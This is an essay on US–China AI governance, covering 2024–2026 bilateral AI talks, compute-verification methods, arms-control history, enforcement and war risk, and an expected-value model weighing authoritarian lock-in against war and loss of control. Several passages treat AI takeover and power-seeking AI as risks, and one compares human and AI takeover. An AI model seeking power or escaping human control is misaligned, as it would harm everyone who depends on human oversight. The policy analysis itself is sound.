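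Under a moratorium, nobody would build superintelligence. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be safe and the public strongly supports it. *AI 2040* includes a long delay as an alternative called Plan S, which a member of the AI Futures Project said might be better than Plan A. A moratorium is simpler to check in one way, because all large training runs would be illegal and inspectors wouldn't have to judge whether each one is safe. But it would have to last the longest, perhaps for decades.

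### What the two governments have agreed

Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, says it has held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI with the Brookings Institution since October 2019. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI but did not issue a joint statement. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

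The Trump administration took up the subject through trade talks. In September 2026, China's commerce ministry said negotiators had held their first AI dialogue under that arrangement (Qin, *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, 2026). Xi then made a state visit to Washington, where he and Trump set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents, with the next exchange due by November. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

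Huxiu's writer suggests that the cargo ship incident led to the deal, since CNN published its story two days before the trade negotiators met. Neither government has linked the two, and Trump and Xi had already discussed better communication about AI risks in May. The incident may have added urgency, but the timing alone doesn't show that it caused the deal.

The September agreement left the hardest parts of a hotline undefined. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, wrote that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to report. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. That position allows a hotline but would rule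 out nearly any more ambitious agreement.

Chinese negotiators seemed to want more detailed rules. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by the Chinese state media account Yuyuan Tantian, said the November talks should define what counts as a major AI risk and decide which incidents countries must report, how quickly, and what happens if they don't.

On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the coming Trump–Xi meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue and help "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release.

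Xi and Trump discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) says Xi called for closer coordination on AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control. Bessent said the two leaders' pledge to keep people involved in military decisions means AI shouldn't act on its own in major military actions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

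No public report of a separate session of the dialogue seems to have appeared by early December. Five days after the Shenzhen meeting, the Caixin opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round as due in November. It pointed out that an incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong, and suggested that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system.

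The military pledge is vague and hard to check. An officer who approves a machine's list of targets in a few seconds is "involved", and each country can decide for itself which actions are major. By late November, neither government had explained how the pledge would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

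### What inspectors could count

An agreement to limit AI development would need verification, a way for each side to check that the other is complying. Most proposals start with computing power. As the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains, the most capable AI needs a great deal of computing power, and governments can track or modify the hardware that provides it.

AI chips are fairly easy to tell apart from ordinary ones. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* puts the price of an Nvidia H100 at $40,000, so a laptop or phone doesn't contain one. Hundreds of cheap chips are a poor substitute because they have too little memory and pass data to each other too slowly. Only a handful of factories can make the best chips, so inspectors could count the chips as they left and check that they had reached a registered data centre.

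*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) compares two ways to confirm where the chips are. Inspectors could start visiting data centres immediately, if governments let them in. Alternatively, the chips could report their location. In one version, a server at a known place sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometres from the server.

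Big data centres also use a lot of electricity. With cooling and other equipment, 100,000 H100s need around 140 megawatts, about as much as a small city. Satellites can see the substations and cooling systems, though a government could hide a data centre beside an aluminium smelter that uses even more power.

Inspectors would have to confirm that registered data centres were doing only what their owners declared, and that nobody was running unregistered ones. The second job is harder. If the world had 50 million H100s and inspectors tracked 98.5% of them, 750,000 would be untracked. One secret project would be unlikely to gather them all, and even if it did, the registered sites would have about 65 times as many. But 750,000 chips is still a lot, and nobody is sure how well a government could hide them. *Additional research for Plan A* reports that the *AI 2040* team disagreed about secret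 projects and remains substantially uncertain.

Imperfect inspections can be enough if cheating takes a long time. Suppose inspectors have a 50% chance of finding a secret project in any given year. They would have an 87.5% chance of finding a three-year project before it finishes. If AI does most of the research and cuts that to six months, the chance falls to about 29%. Inspections that are good enough today might therefore fail during an intelligence explosion.

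### Checking without giving away secrets

Counting chips doesn't reveal how they are used, because the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions with an old one. An inspector who reads the code to find out may learn the methods that keep a company ahead. Even a list of data centres would help an enemy planning to bomb them.

Engineers are working on ways to check a computation without revealing its contents. One idea is to limit how much data can pass between small groups of chips. Answering questions with a finished model requires little data transfer, perhaps 2 megabytes of input for a million tokens (the small pieces of text a model processes). A large training run would exceed the data or computing limits by a factor of a million or more, so inspectors could rule out such a run without reading anyone's questions or code.

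Inspectors could check that the chips had been running the declared model by repeating a small sample of the work on a sealed computer that both countries had examined. The computer would report only whether the answers matched. American, Russian and international experts developed similar equipment in the 1990s to confirm that a container held weapons plutonium without revealing the weapon's design, though they never put it into regular use. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a draft system, designed for rival states, that owners could add to existing data centres. According to the summary of *AI 2040*, the necessary technology would take one or two years to develop.

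*AI 2040* takes almost the opposite approach to research secrets and requires developers to make their ideas public. If everyone can see how companies are building AI, outside researchers can spot dangerous methods, and governments have less to steal. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* supports this, arguing that people could learn what is frightening and stop doing it. But China would gain more from publication than America if American methods are better. Published methods would also help anyone running a secret project.

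Inspectors can't count ideas, and a finished model can fit on a portable drive. If one country secretly copied a model before an agreement began, it would still have the copy even without its chips.

### Why one arms agreement failed and another worked

The United States tried to negotiate from a technological monopoly in 1946. Bernard Baruch, its representative on the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority to own or manage everything dangerous in the nuclear industry, from uranium mines to the largest reactors. The idea came from a report by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, who argued that inspectors couldn't reliably catch a country diverting fuel from plants it was allowed to run. If the authority alone could run such plants, any plant run by a country would be proof of cheating. The Multinational AGI Consortium would give inspectors a similar advantage.

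Baruch added punishments that no great power could veto. America would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted countries to ban and destroy the bombs first. It saw foreign inspectors as spies and noticed that America would keep its knowledge of bomb-making while Soviet scientists would lose the chance to catch up. The commission approved the plan in December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further. Better terms might not have helped, since Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb.

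The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 did much better. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and the two countries destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991. Because the ban was total, finding even one would prove a violation. American inspectors lived outside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, where they measured vehicles coming out and could X-ray some railway cars, without needing to see how the factory made its missiles. The treaty lasted until 2019, when America withdrew over a Russian missile that it had publicly called a violation five years earlier.

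Inspectors could count chips at factory gates in much the same way. But as Aschenbrenner argues, cheating on an AI treaty could bring a much larger reward than hiding a few missiles did in the 1980s. A newly published idea can also make existing AI chips more powerful in effect, which isn't true of missiles.

### Better algorithms weaken chip limits

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing power. Suppose a dangerous AI system currently needs *M* times as much computing power as a cheat could hide, and better algorithms reduce the amount needed by a factor of *g* each year. The cheat could then build it after

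ln *M* / ln *g* years.

The table gives the result when *M* is 100.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Time until a secret project is big enough |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 11.4 years |
| 3 times | 4.2 years |
| 10 times | 2 years |

A threefold improvement is close to what Epoch AI estimated for language models in 2024, and AI researchers could make it faster. If better inspections cut the number of hidden chips tenfold, they would gain 5.7 years at the slowest of these rates but only one year at the fastest. A lasting agreement therefore has to slow research as well as find chips.

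*AI 2040* includes measures for agreeing on limits and checking them, but a commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement thought they fell far short. The commenter expected researchers to discover an algorithm that could produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and wanted governments to punish people for spreading such knowledge. Chinese officials would work in American laboratories and Americans in Chinese ones, so that neither government kept secrets from the other.

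Another reader objected that if both governments knew of a very efficient algorithm, each could run it in secret. The agreement would then hold only if both were so afraid of losing control that they refused to run it even if the other might. A member of the project added that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

Limiting chips may also slow progress in algorithms, which gives supporters of chip limits a decent reply to the objection about algorithms. One reader estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of computing power, because researchers need it to test which ideas work at scale. Someone who had worked on the scenario would rely on this even more, restricting the chip supply heavily while letting research continue, which they thought could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. But the limits would not work against a method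 that needed little computing power from the start, and nobody can rule one out.

### Could enforcement itself mean war?

An agreement needs a response to cheating. In a TIME essay, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (2023), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for militaries. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of chips, he wrote, member countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He argued that they should fear a broken moratorium more than a war between nations, and accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs.

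Yudkowsky expects superintelligence built with anything like current methods to kill everyone, so he considers even nuclear war a smaller disaster. People who think AI is probably controllable will see his proposal as risking millions of lives over a danger that may not exist. Yudkowsky has replied that he was describing how states would enforce a treaty, not calling for private violence or a nuclear first strike. If everyone knew the rule and believed it would be enforced, nobody should need to enforce it.

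That reply is fairly good when America and China both belong to the agreement and a weaker country breaks it. They could cut off that country's chips and money before resorting to an airstrike, and would be unlikely to fight each other over one. The reply is much less reassuring when America or China cheats, because an airstrike on a data centre in either country would be an attack on a nuclear power, with all the dangers of mutual sabotage.

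Enforcers can also be wrong about whether a country is breaking the rules. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 after accusing it of hiding chemical and biological weapons and reviving its nuclear programme. United Nations inspectors had found no such weapons in the months before, and searches after the invasion found no active programmes. Evidence about AI could be even more ambiguous, since the chips in a hidden building might be used for weather forecasting.

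A country could instead respond to cheating by withdrawing and resuming development. This avoids war but restarts the race, and it deters cheating only if the country that withdraws can catch up. The agreement would therefore need to reveal cheating well before a secret project succeeded. Some readers think *AI 2040* predicts that the slowdown will eventually collapse, which is why the plan uses the time for alignment research.

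An agreement could still make war less likely. Without one, each government has to guess what the other is building and decide alone what would justify an attack. Regular inspections would settle many false alarms, and agreed limits would reduce misunderstandings. These benefits are greatest if the agreement sets out how the two countries will handle disputes, with force as a last resort.

### Does an American lead bring China to the table?

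Some supporters of an agreement also want America to stay ahead. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues for extending America's lead over China to gain time and leverage, while speeding up work on verification. This is a milder version of Aschenbrenner's plan to negotiate once America is clearly winning.

The history of arms control gives some support to the idea that strength helps a country negotiate limits. It seems to help when the country is visibly willing to trade some of that strength away. NATO began deploying new missiles in Europe in 1983, after offering to cancel them if the Soviet Union removed its own. Soviet negotiators walked out, but later returned and agreed to eliminate such missiles on both sides. Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power probably mattered at least as much as the deployment. The Baruch Plan is evidence against the idea, since the United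 States had a monopoly on the bomb and still got no agreement. The missile treaties of 1972 came only after the Soviet Union had largely caught up.

An AI agreement may run into domestic opposition. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that the AI 2040 plan offers China access to algorithms and time for its companies to catch up. Those terms might attract Beijing, but they are the ones Washington is least likely to accept. A deal that kept a decisive American advantage would look to Beijing like containment. Better inspections wouldn't solve this, because the two countries would still disagree about who should be ahead when the agreement ended.

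Washington has so far kept its lead in AI out of the bargaining. Bessent said after Shenzhen that American laboratories must stay ahead because their lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Huxiu reported that the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, had said before the September summit that chip controls weren't on the agenda. The two countries can agree on a hotline without discussing those controls, but Beijing would be reluctant to let foreign inspectors count its chips while Washington still decided how many China could buy.

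## How much added war risk would a lead be worth?

Without an agreement that both governments can verify, longtermists have to decide how much added risk of war they would accept for a lead in AI. They can do this by adding up the changes in each risk. A lead may make authoritarian lock-in less likely, but seeking one may make both war and loss of control more likely.

### A worked example

Five numbers are enough for a rough answer:

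- *a* is how much a policy cuts the chance of authoritarian lock-in.
- *L* is the share of the future's value that lock-in would destroy.
- *r* is how much the policy adds to the chance of great-power war.
- *x* is the chance that such a war leads to existential catastrophe.
- *m* is how much the policy adds to the chance of a catastrophic loss of control.

The net gain, as a share of the future's value, is

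*aL* − *rx* − *m*

For simplicity, the formula assumes that a catastrophe from war or from loss of control destroys everything the future could be worth.

In an example with invented numbers, a policy cuts the chance of lock-in by 2 percentage points, and lock-in would destroy half of the future's value. The policy also raises the chance of war by 5 points, and one such war in ten ends in existential catastrophe. It has no effect on loss of control.

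The policy's expected gain is 2% × 0.5, or 1% of the future's value. The added war risk reduces that value by 5% × 10%, or 0.5%, leaving a net gain of 0.5%. The gain and loss would be equal if the policy made war 10 percentage points more likely.

If the policy also makes loss of control 1 point more likely because developers hurry, the gain of 0.5 points becomes a loss of 0.5 points. The added danger from AI cancels the whole benefit of the lead, so the policy could break even only if it did not raise the chance of war at all.

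A lead is worth at most (*aL* − *m*) ÷ *x* in added war risk. With these numbers, one point of added risk from AI is as bad as ten points of added risk of war. Many longtermists should therefore care more about *m* and *L* than about *r*, even if they first worried about war.

### How likely is a war to ruin the future?

In *The Precipice*, Ord put the total chance of existential catastrophe this century at one in six. He attributed a tenth of that risk to great-power war in the March 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, which works out to one in 60, or about 1.7 percentage points. He put the risk from AI at 10%, combining even odds that people build something more intelligent than themselves this century with a one-in-five chance that they then lose control of their future. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* points out that Ord meant such numbers to show only the right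 order of magnitude.

To estimate *x*, we also need the chance of war. Clare's profile for 80,000 Hours, first published in 2023, includes an estimated 45% chance of a major great-power war by 2100. Dividing Ord's 1.7 points by 45% gives an *x* of about 4%. That is probably too high for the fighting alone, because Ord's figure also includes harm from peacetime rivalry.

Clare's own guess is that war has a 0.05% to 2% chance of directly and seriously damaging the long-term future this century. If nearly all of that danger comes from great-power wars, *x* is between about 0.1% and 4%.

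For the low end, Clare considered five ways a war could kill everyone: conventional fighting, nuclear weapons, biological weapons, AI and weapons not yet invented. Each got about a 0.005% chance, for a total of 0.025%. For the high end, Clare looked at a statistical model of past wars by the political scientist Bear Braumoeller, in which any given war has at least a 1 in 3,300 chance of causing extinction. At that rate, fifty wars in a century would carry a risk of about 1.5%, but Clare thought this was too high and chose a maximum of 1%. Clare then roughly doubled both ends of the range to allow for wars that leave survivors but change history for the worse.

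The model has to extrapolate far beyond past wars, because a war that killed everyone would be over 100 times larger than World War II. Clare and Martin (2022), in *How bad could a war get?*, found no strong technological reason to expect the pattern of past wars to continue that far. *Can a war cause human extinction?* disputes Clare's earlier estimate of about 1%. One forum user preferred roughly one in 16 trillion a year. Another found such confidence hard to believe, given Ukraine and Taiwan.

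Some of these people are measuring different things. In the comments on *How bad could a war get?*, one person said they had been thinking of the risk excluding AI, biological and nuclear weapons. That risk may be very small, but these are also what make a modern great-power war so dangerous.

The worked example sets *x* at 10%, more than twice the highest figure that Ord's or Clare's estimates imply. If *x* is 4%, the policy breaks even at 25 points of added war risk instead of 10. If *x* is 0.1%, the policy would lose less than the 1 point it gained even if it made war certain.

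Opponents of a lead can still argue that a war over superintelligence would be worse than Clare's average. Each government might think that losing meant permanent subjection, which would make the war hard to stop, and AI might supply new weapons during the fighting. Clare's range also leaves out indirect harm, such as a breakdown in cooperation that leads somebody to release a dangerous AI system. These are good reasons to consider a higher *x*, but they don't show that it should be 10%.

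### How bad would lock-in be, and would it last?

Views on lock-in differ even more, partly because they depend on what makes a future good. OscarD (2025), in *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*, thought that people ruled by a Chinese Communist Party with superintelligence might live fairly well and have somewhat more freedom than today, since leaders who can't be overthrown have less to fear from dissent. But OscarD expected such a future to miss most of its possible value, because a society run by a few people would be worse at discovering its moral mistakes. By this standard, *L* could be well above 0.5 even if almost nobody was miserable.

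Another forum user, who built a simulation of the race, rated a future led by China at 80–85% of the value of one led by an international project, and a future led by America at 95%. That makes *L* about 0.1 to 0.15. A commenter on *Against Maxipok* thought most harmful lock-ins would leave a world less than a tenth as good as it could have been, which would put *L* above 0.9. With the other numbers from the worked example, a lead would be worth up to 2 percentage points of added war risk if *L* is 0.1 and up to 18 if it is 0.9.

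"Maxipok" is short for maximising the probability of an OK outcome, meaning one without existential catastrophe. Forethought's *Against Maxipok* rejects it as a guide to action. It gives the example of a world government that would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to zero but lock in authoritarian control. If that control destroyed more than 1% of the future's value, the loss would outweigh the gain. The same reasoning can support seeking a lead. A lock-in that destroyed 40% of the future's value wouldn't count as an existential catastrophe, since most of the value would survive, but preventing it would still be worth a great deal.

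The loss from lock-in also depends on how long it lasts. A dictatorship that fell after a thousand years would be terrible for those who lived under it, but would take up very little of a future lasting hundreds of millions of years. If a regime would destroy 90% of the future's value by lasting forever, but has only a one-in-three chance of lasting that long, *L* is about 0.3, and the added war risk worth accepting falls to 6 points.

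Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* gives one of the few published numbers on permanence. It estimates that the variance in the future's value, a measure of how widely possible outcomes differ, will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. This supports taking lock-in seriously, but it also implies that much would remain undecided. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) argues that longtermists make too little use of economics, political science and law, and that these fields tend to make bad futures look less likely. If so, there is less lock-in for an American lead to prevent, and *a* should be smaller.

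The result also depends on how bad lock-in is compared with loss of control. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* suggests that an AI in charge of the world might behave better than a person would. Current models are kinder and more honest than most people, though training them to do more economic work could change that. If lock-in under a human dictator were as bad as losing control (*L* = 1), the policy in the worked example would gain 2 points from preventing lock-in and would still be 0.5 points ahead after adding a point of risk from AI.

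One commenter in a LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* recalled that several people there had already considered the question and concluded that human rule was probably better. Rendall and colleagues also think loss of control could be far worse than losing the race or fighting a war. Extinction is permanent, whereas people living under a dictatorship might one day change it.

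### Numbers nobody has

There are no defensible estimates of *a*, *r* or *m*. Each is the difference between what would happen with a policy and without it, and nobody can observe both.

People may overestimate *a* by imagining that America can choose which country builds AGI. A commenter in *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win the AI race?* thought the choice was usually about timing, such as whether China gets AGI 6 to 12 months after America or only 3 to 6 months after. A few extra months might prevent lock-in if an intelligence explosion happened during them, but otherwise they might change very little.

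RAND's researchers judged preventive attack unlikely but gave no percentage, and surveys about Taiwan can't isolate the effect of one policy. Clare thinks there is about a one-in-three chance of a war between great powers before 2050. If all 5 percentage points of added risk in the worked example fell before 2050, the policy would raise that chance to about 38%, a large effect for a single policy. The policy could also lower the risk. OscarD argued for an American lead but called its effect on the chance of war "murky", since a country far behind may either give up or become desperate.

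The evidence on *m*, the part of the danger that a policy adds, is no better. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least a 50% chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043, but that is a view about the total danger.

Even the sign of *m* is disputed. Critics of racing think it is positive because they expect developers to cut corners. Aschenbrenner expects America to spend part of a long lead on safety, which would make *m* negative. If the policy in the worked example made loss of control half a point less likely, its net benefit would be a full point, worth up to 15 points of added war risk.

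Officials may accept much larger risks than this. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that fear of falling behind could push officials "to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control". If lock-in would destroy half of the future's value, racing that adds 10 percentage points to the chance of losing control makes sense only if it cuts the chance of lock-in by more than 20 points, even if it adds no risk of war. Officials who accept that risk must be very confident that racing works or think defeat is nearly as bad as extinction.

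The forum user filled in the missing numbers anyway, in a simulation that gave racing an average value of 0.75 and leaving China to build the AI alone 0.72, on a scale from 0 for extinction to 1 for success by an international project. Campaigning for that project beat racing if the campaign had a 20% chance of success, but not if it had a 10% chance. The user was surprised that racing did so well. However, the simulation had no term for war, and it assumed a 10% chance of catastrophe if America won the race, while the user's own estimate was about 55%. A reader called the simulation false precision, and the user replied that trying harder to estimate something shouldn't make the answer worse. That seems right, as long as nobody chooses a policy because of a 0.03 gap between two averages.

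### What the simple sum leaves out

The five numbers affect each other. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* warns that a bet that looks good in isolation can become bad once other countries react. If America's effort leads China to race in earnest, *a* may shrink while *r* and *m* grow. People who estimate each number separately, assuming that China does nothing new, will overestimate the policy's value.

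War can also bring about the other two disasters. The winner might make its rule permanent, as Clare suggested, and either side might use an AI system that it would have kept testing in peacetime. Suppose that a great-power war adds 10 points to the chance of losing control of AI, on top of its 10% chance of causing catastrophe in other ways. Each added point of war risk then does twice as much harm. If the policy in the worked example had no direct effect on loss of control, it would break even at 5 points of added war risk instead of 10, and so would gain nothing. Anyone who makes this correction has to leave wartime haste out of *m* to avoid counting it twice.

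A high chance of losing control of AI also makes a lead less useful against lock-in. Suppose a policy would cut the chance of lock-in by 2 percentage points if people could control AI, but there is a 50% chance that they can't, whoever builds it. The policy then cuts the chance of lock-in by only 1 point. Someone very pessimistic about control may therefore care little about who wins, even if they don't think well of the Chinese government.

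The formula also ignores deaths that don't affect the long run, which no reasonable moral view would do. World War II killed about 66 million people. Raising the chance of an equally deadly war by 5 percentage points would cause 3.3 million more deaths on average, or 40 million if the war killed 800 million. These deaths would be a strong objection to the policy even if humanity were sure to recover, and longtermists who see the future as only *a* key priority should count them in full.

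The present generation also has a lot to lose from AI. If loss of control killed everyone, each added percentage point of risk would mean over 80 million deaths on average. Someone who cared only about people alive today could therefore still think that *m* mattered more than *r*. They might care less about lock-in, since most of the harm from a permanent dictatorship would fall on people not yet born.

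All of these figures describe the effect of a government's policy, and one organisation usually has only a small influence on whether the government adopts it. If a think tank makes the government 1 percentage point more likely to adopt the policy in the worked example, the expected gain from the think tank's work is 0.005 percentage points, compared with 0.5 for the policy itself. That is one part in 20,000 of the future's value, which many longtermists would still consider worthwhile, given how much they think is at stake.

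But the downsides of advocacy may not shrink in proportion. A campaign for a national AI project could fail in Congress and still convince Beijing that America intends to race. The think tank would then have added to the danger of war without bringing America any closer to a lead. It could also have spent its money on something else. Clare guesses that reducing the chance of great-power conflict by a given amount is at least ten times harder than reducing a specific risk, such as a biological catastrophe, by the same amount. People who work on AI safety directly may like that comparison, but they still need to check whether their work makes conflict more likely.

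### Same values, opposite policies

In another example with invented numbers, two longtermists agree that lock-in would destroy half of the future's value and that one great-power war in ten would end in existential catastrophe. They disagree only about what a policy to widen America's lead would do.

| | Supporter | Opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in the chance of lock-in | 2 points | 0.5 points |
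| Added chance of war | 1 point | 5 points |
| Change in the chance of losing control | 0.5 points lower | 1 point higher |
| Net effect on the future's value | 1.4 points gained | 1.25 points lost |

The supporter expects America to use its lead for safety and China to accept being behind. The opponent expects American companies to keep hurrying and China to respond. Most of the difference between their totals comes from loss of control.

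The supporter and the opponent would still disagree about the policy if they changed their estimates of how bad lock-in would be. The policy would still gain 0.6 points if the supporter thought lock-in would destroy only a tenth of the future's value, and it would still lose 1.05 points if the opponent thought lock-in would destroy nine-tenths. Arguing about how bad Chinese rule would be might therefore not change either person's mind about the policy.

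Wei Dai, replying to OscarD, was torn and thought a future dominated by the Chinese Communist Party might be slightly better than one led by the West. Both wanted a future open to better moral ideas, but Wei Dai doubted that Western government would survive AGI. Wei Dai also said that while the moral views OscarD favoured are more common in the West than in China, so is the belief that some people deserve eternal punishment, and by a proportionately wider margin. The researcher David Althaus answered with a survey in which 16–19% of Chinese respondents consistently endorsed such punishment, compared with 10–14% of Americans. Wei Dai suspected that some of the Chinese respondents had answered carelessly.

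In *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win the AI race?*, one participant had heard the same people say at one time that they mainly feared China's carelessness with AI, and at another that they mainly feared its values. A second participant attributed about two-fifths of the badness of a Chinese victory to a higher risk of AI taking over, and three-fifths to a worse future if AI didn't take over. They added that some of the two-fifths might come from the race being close. That part would depend on how hard both countries raced, and America could make it worse by trying to win.
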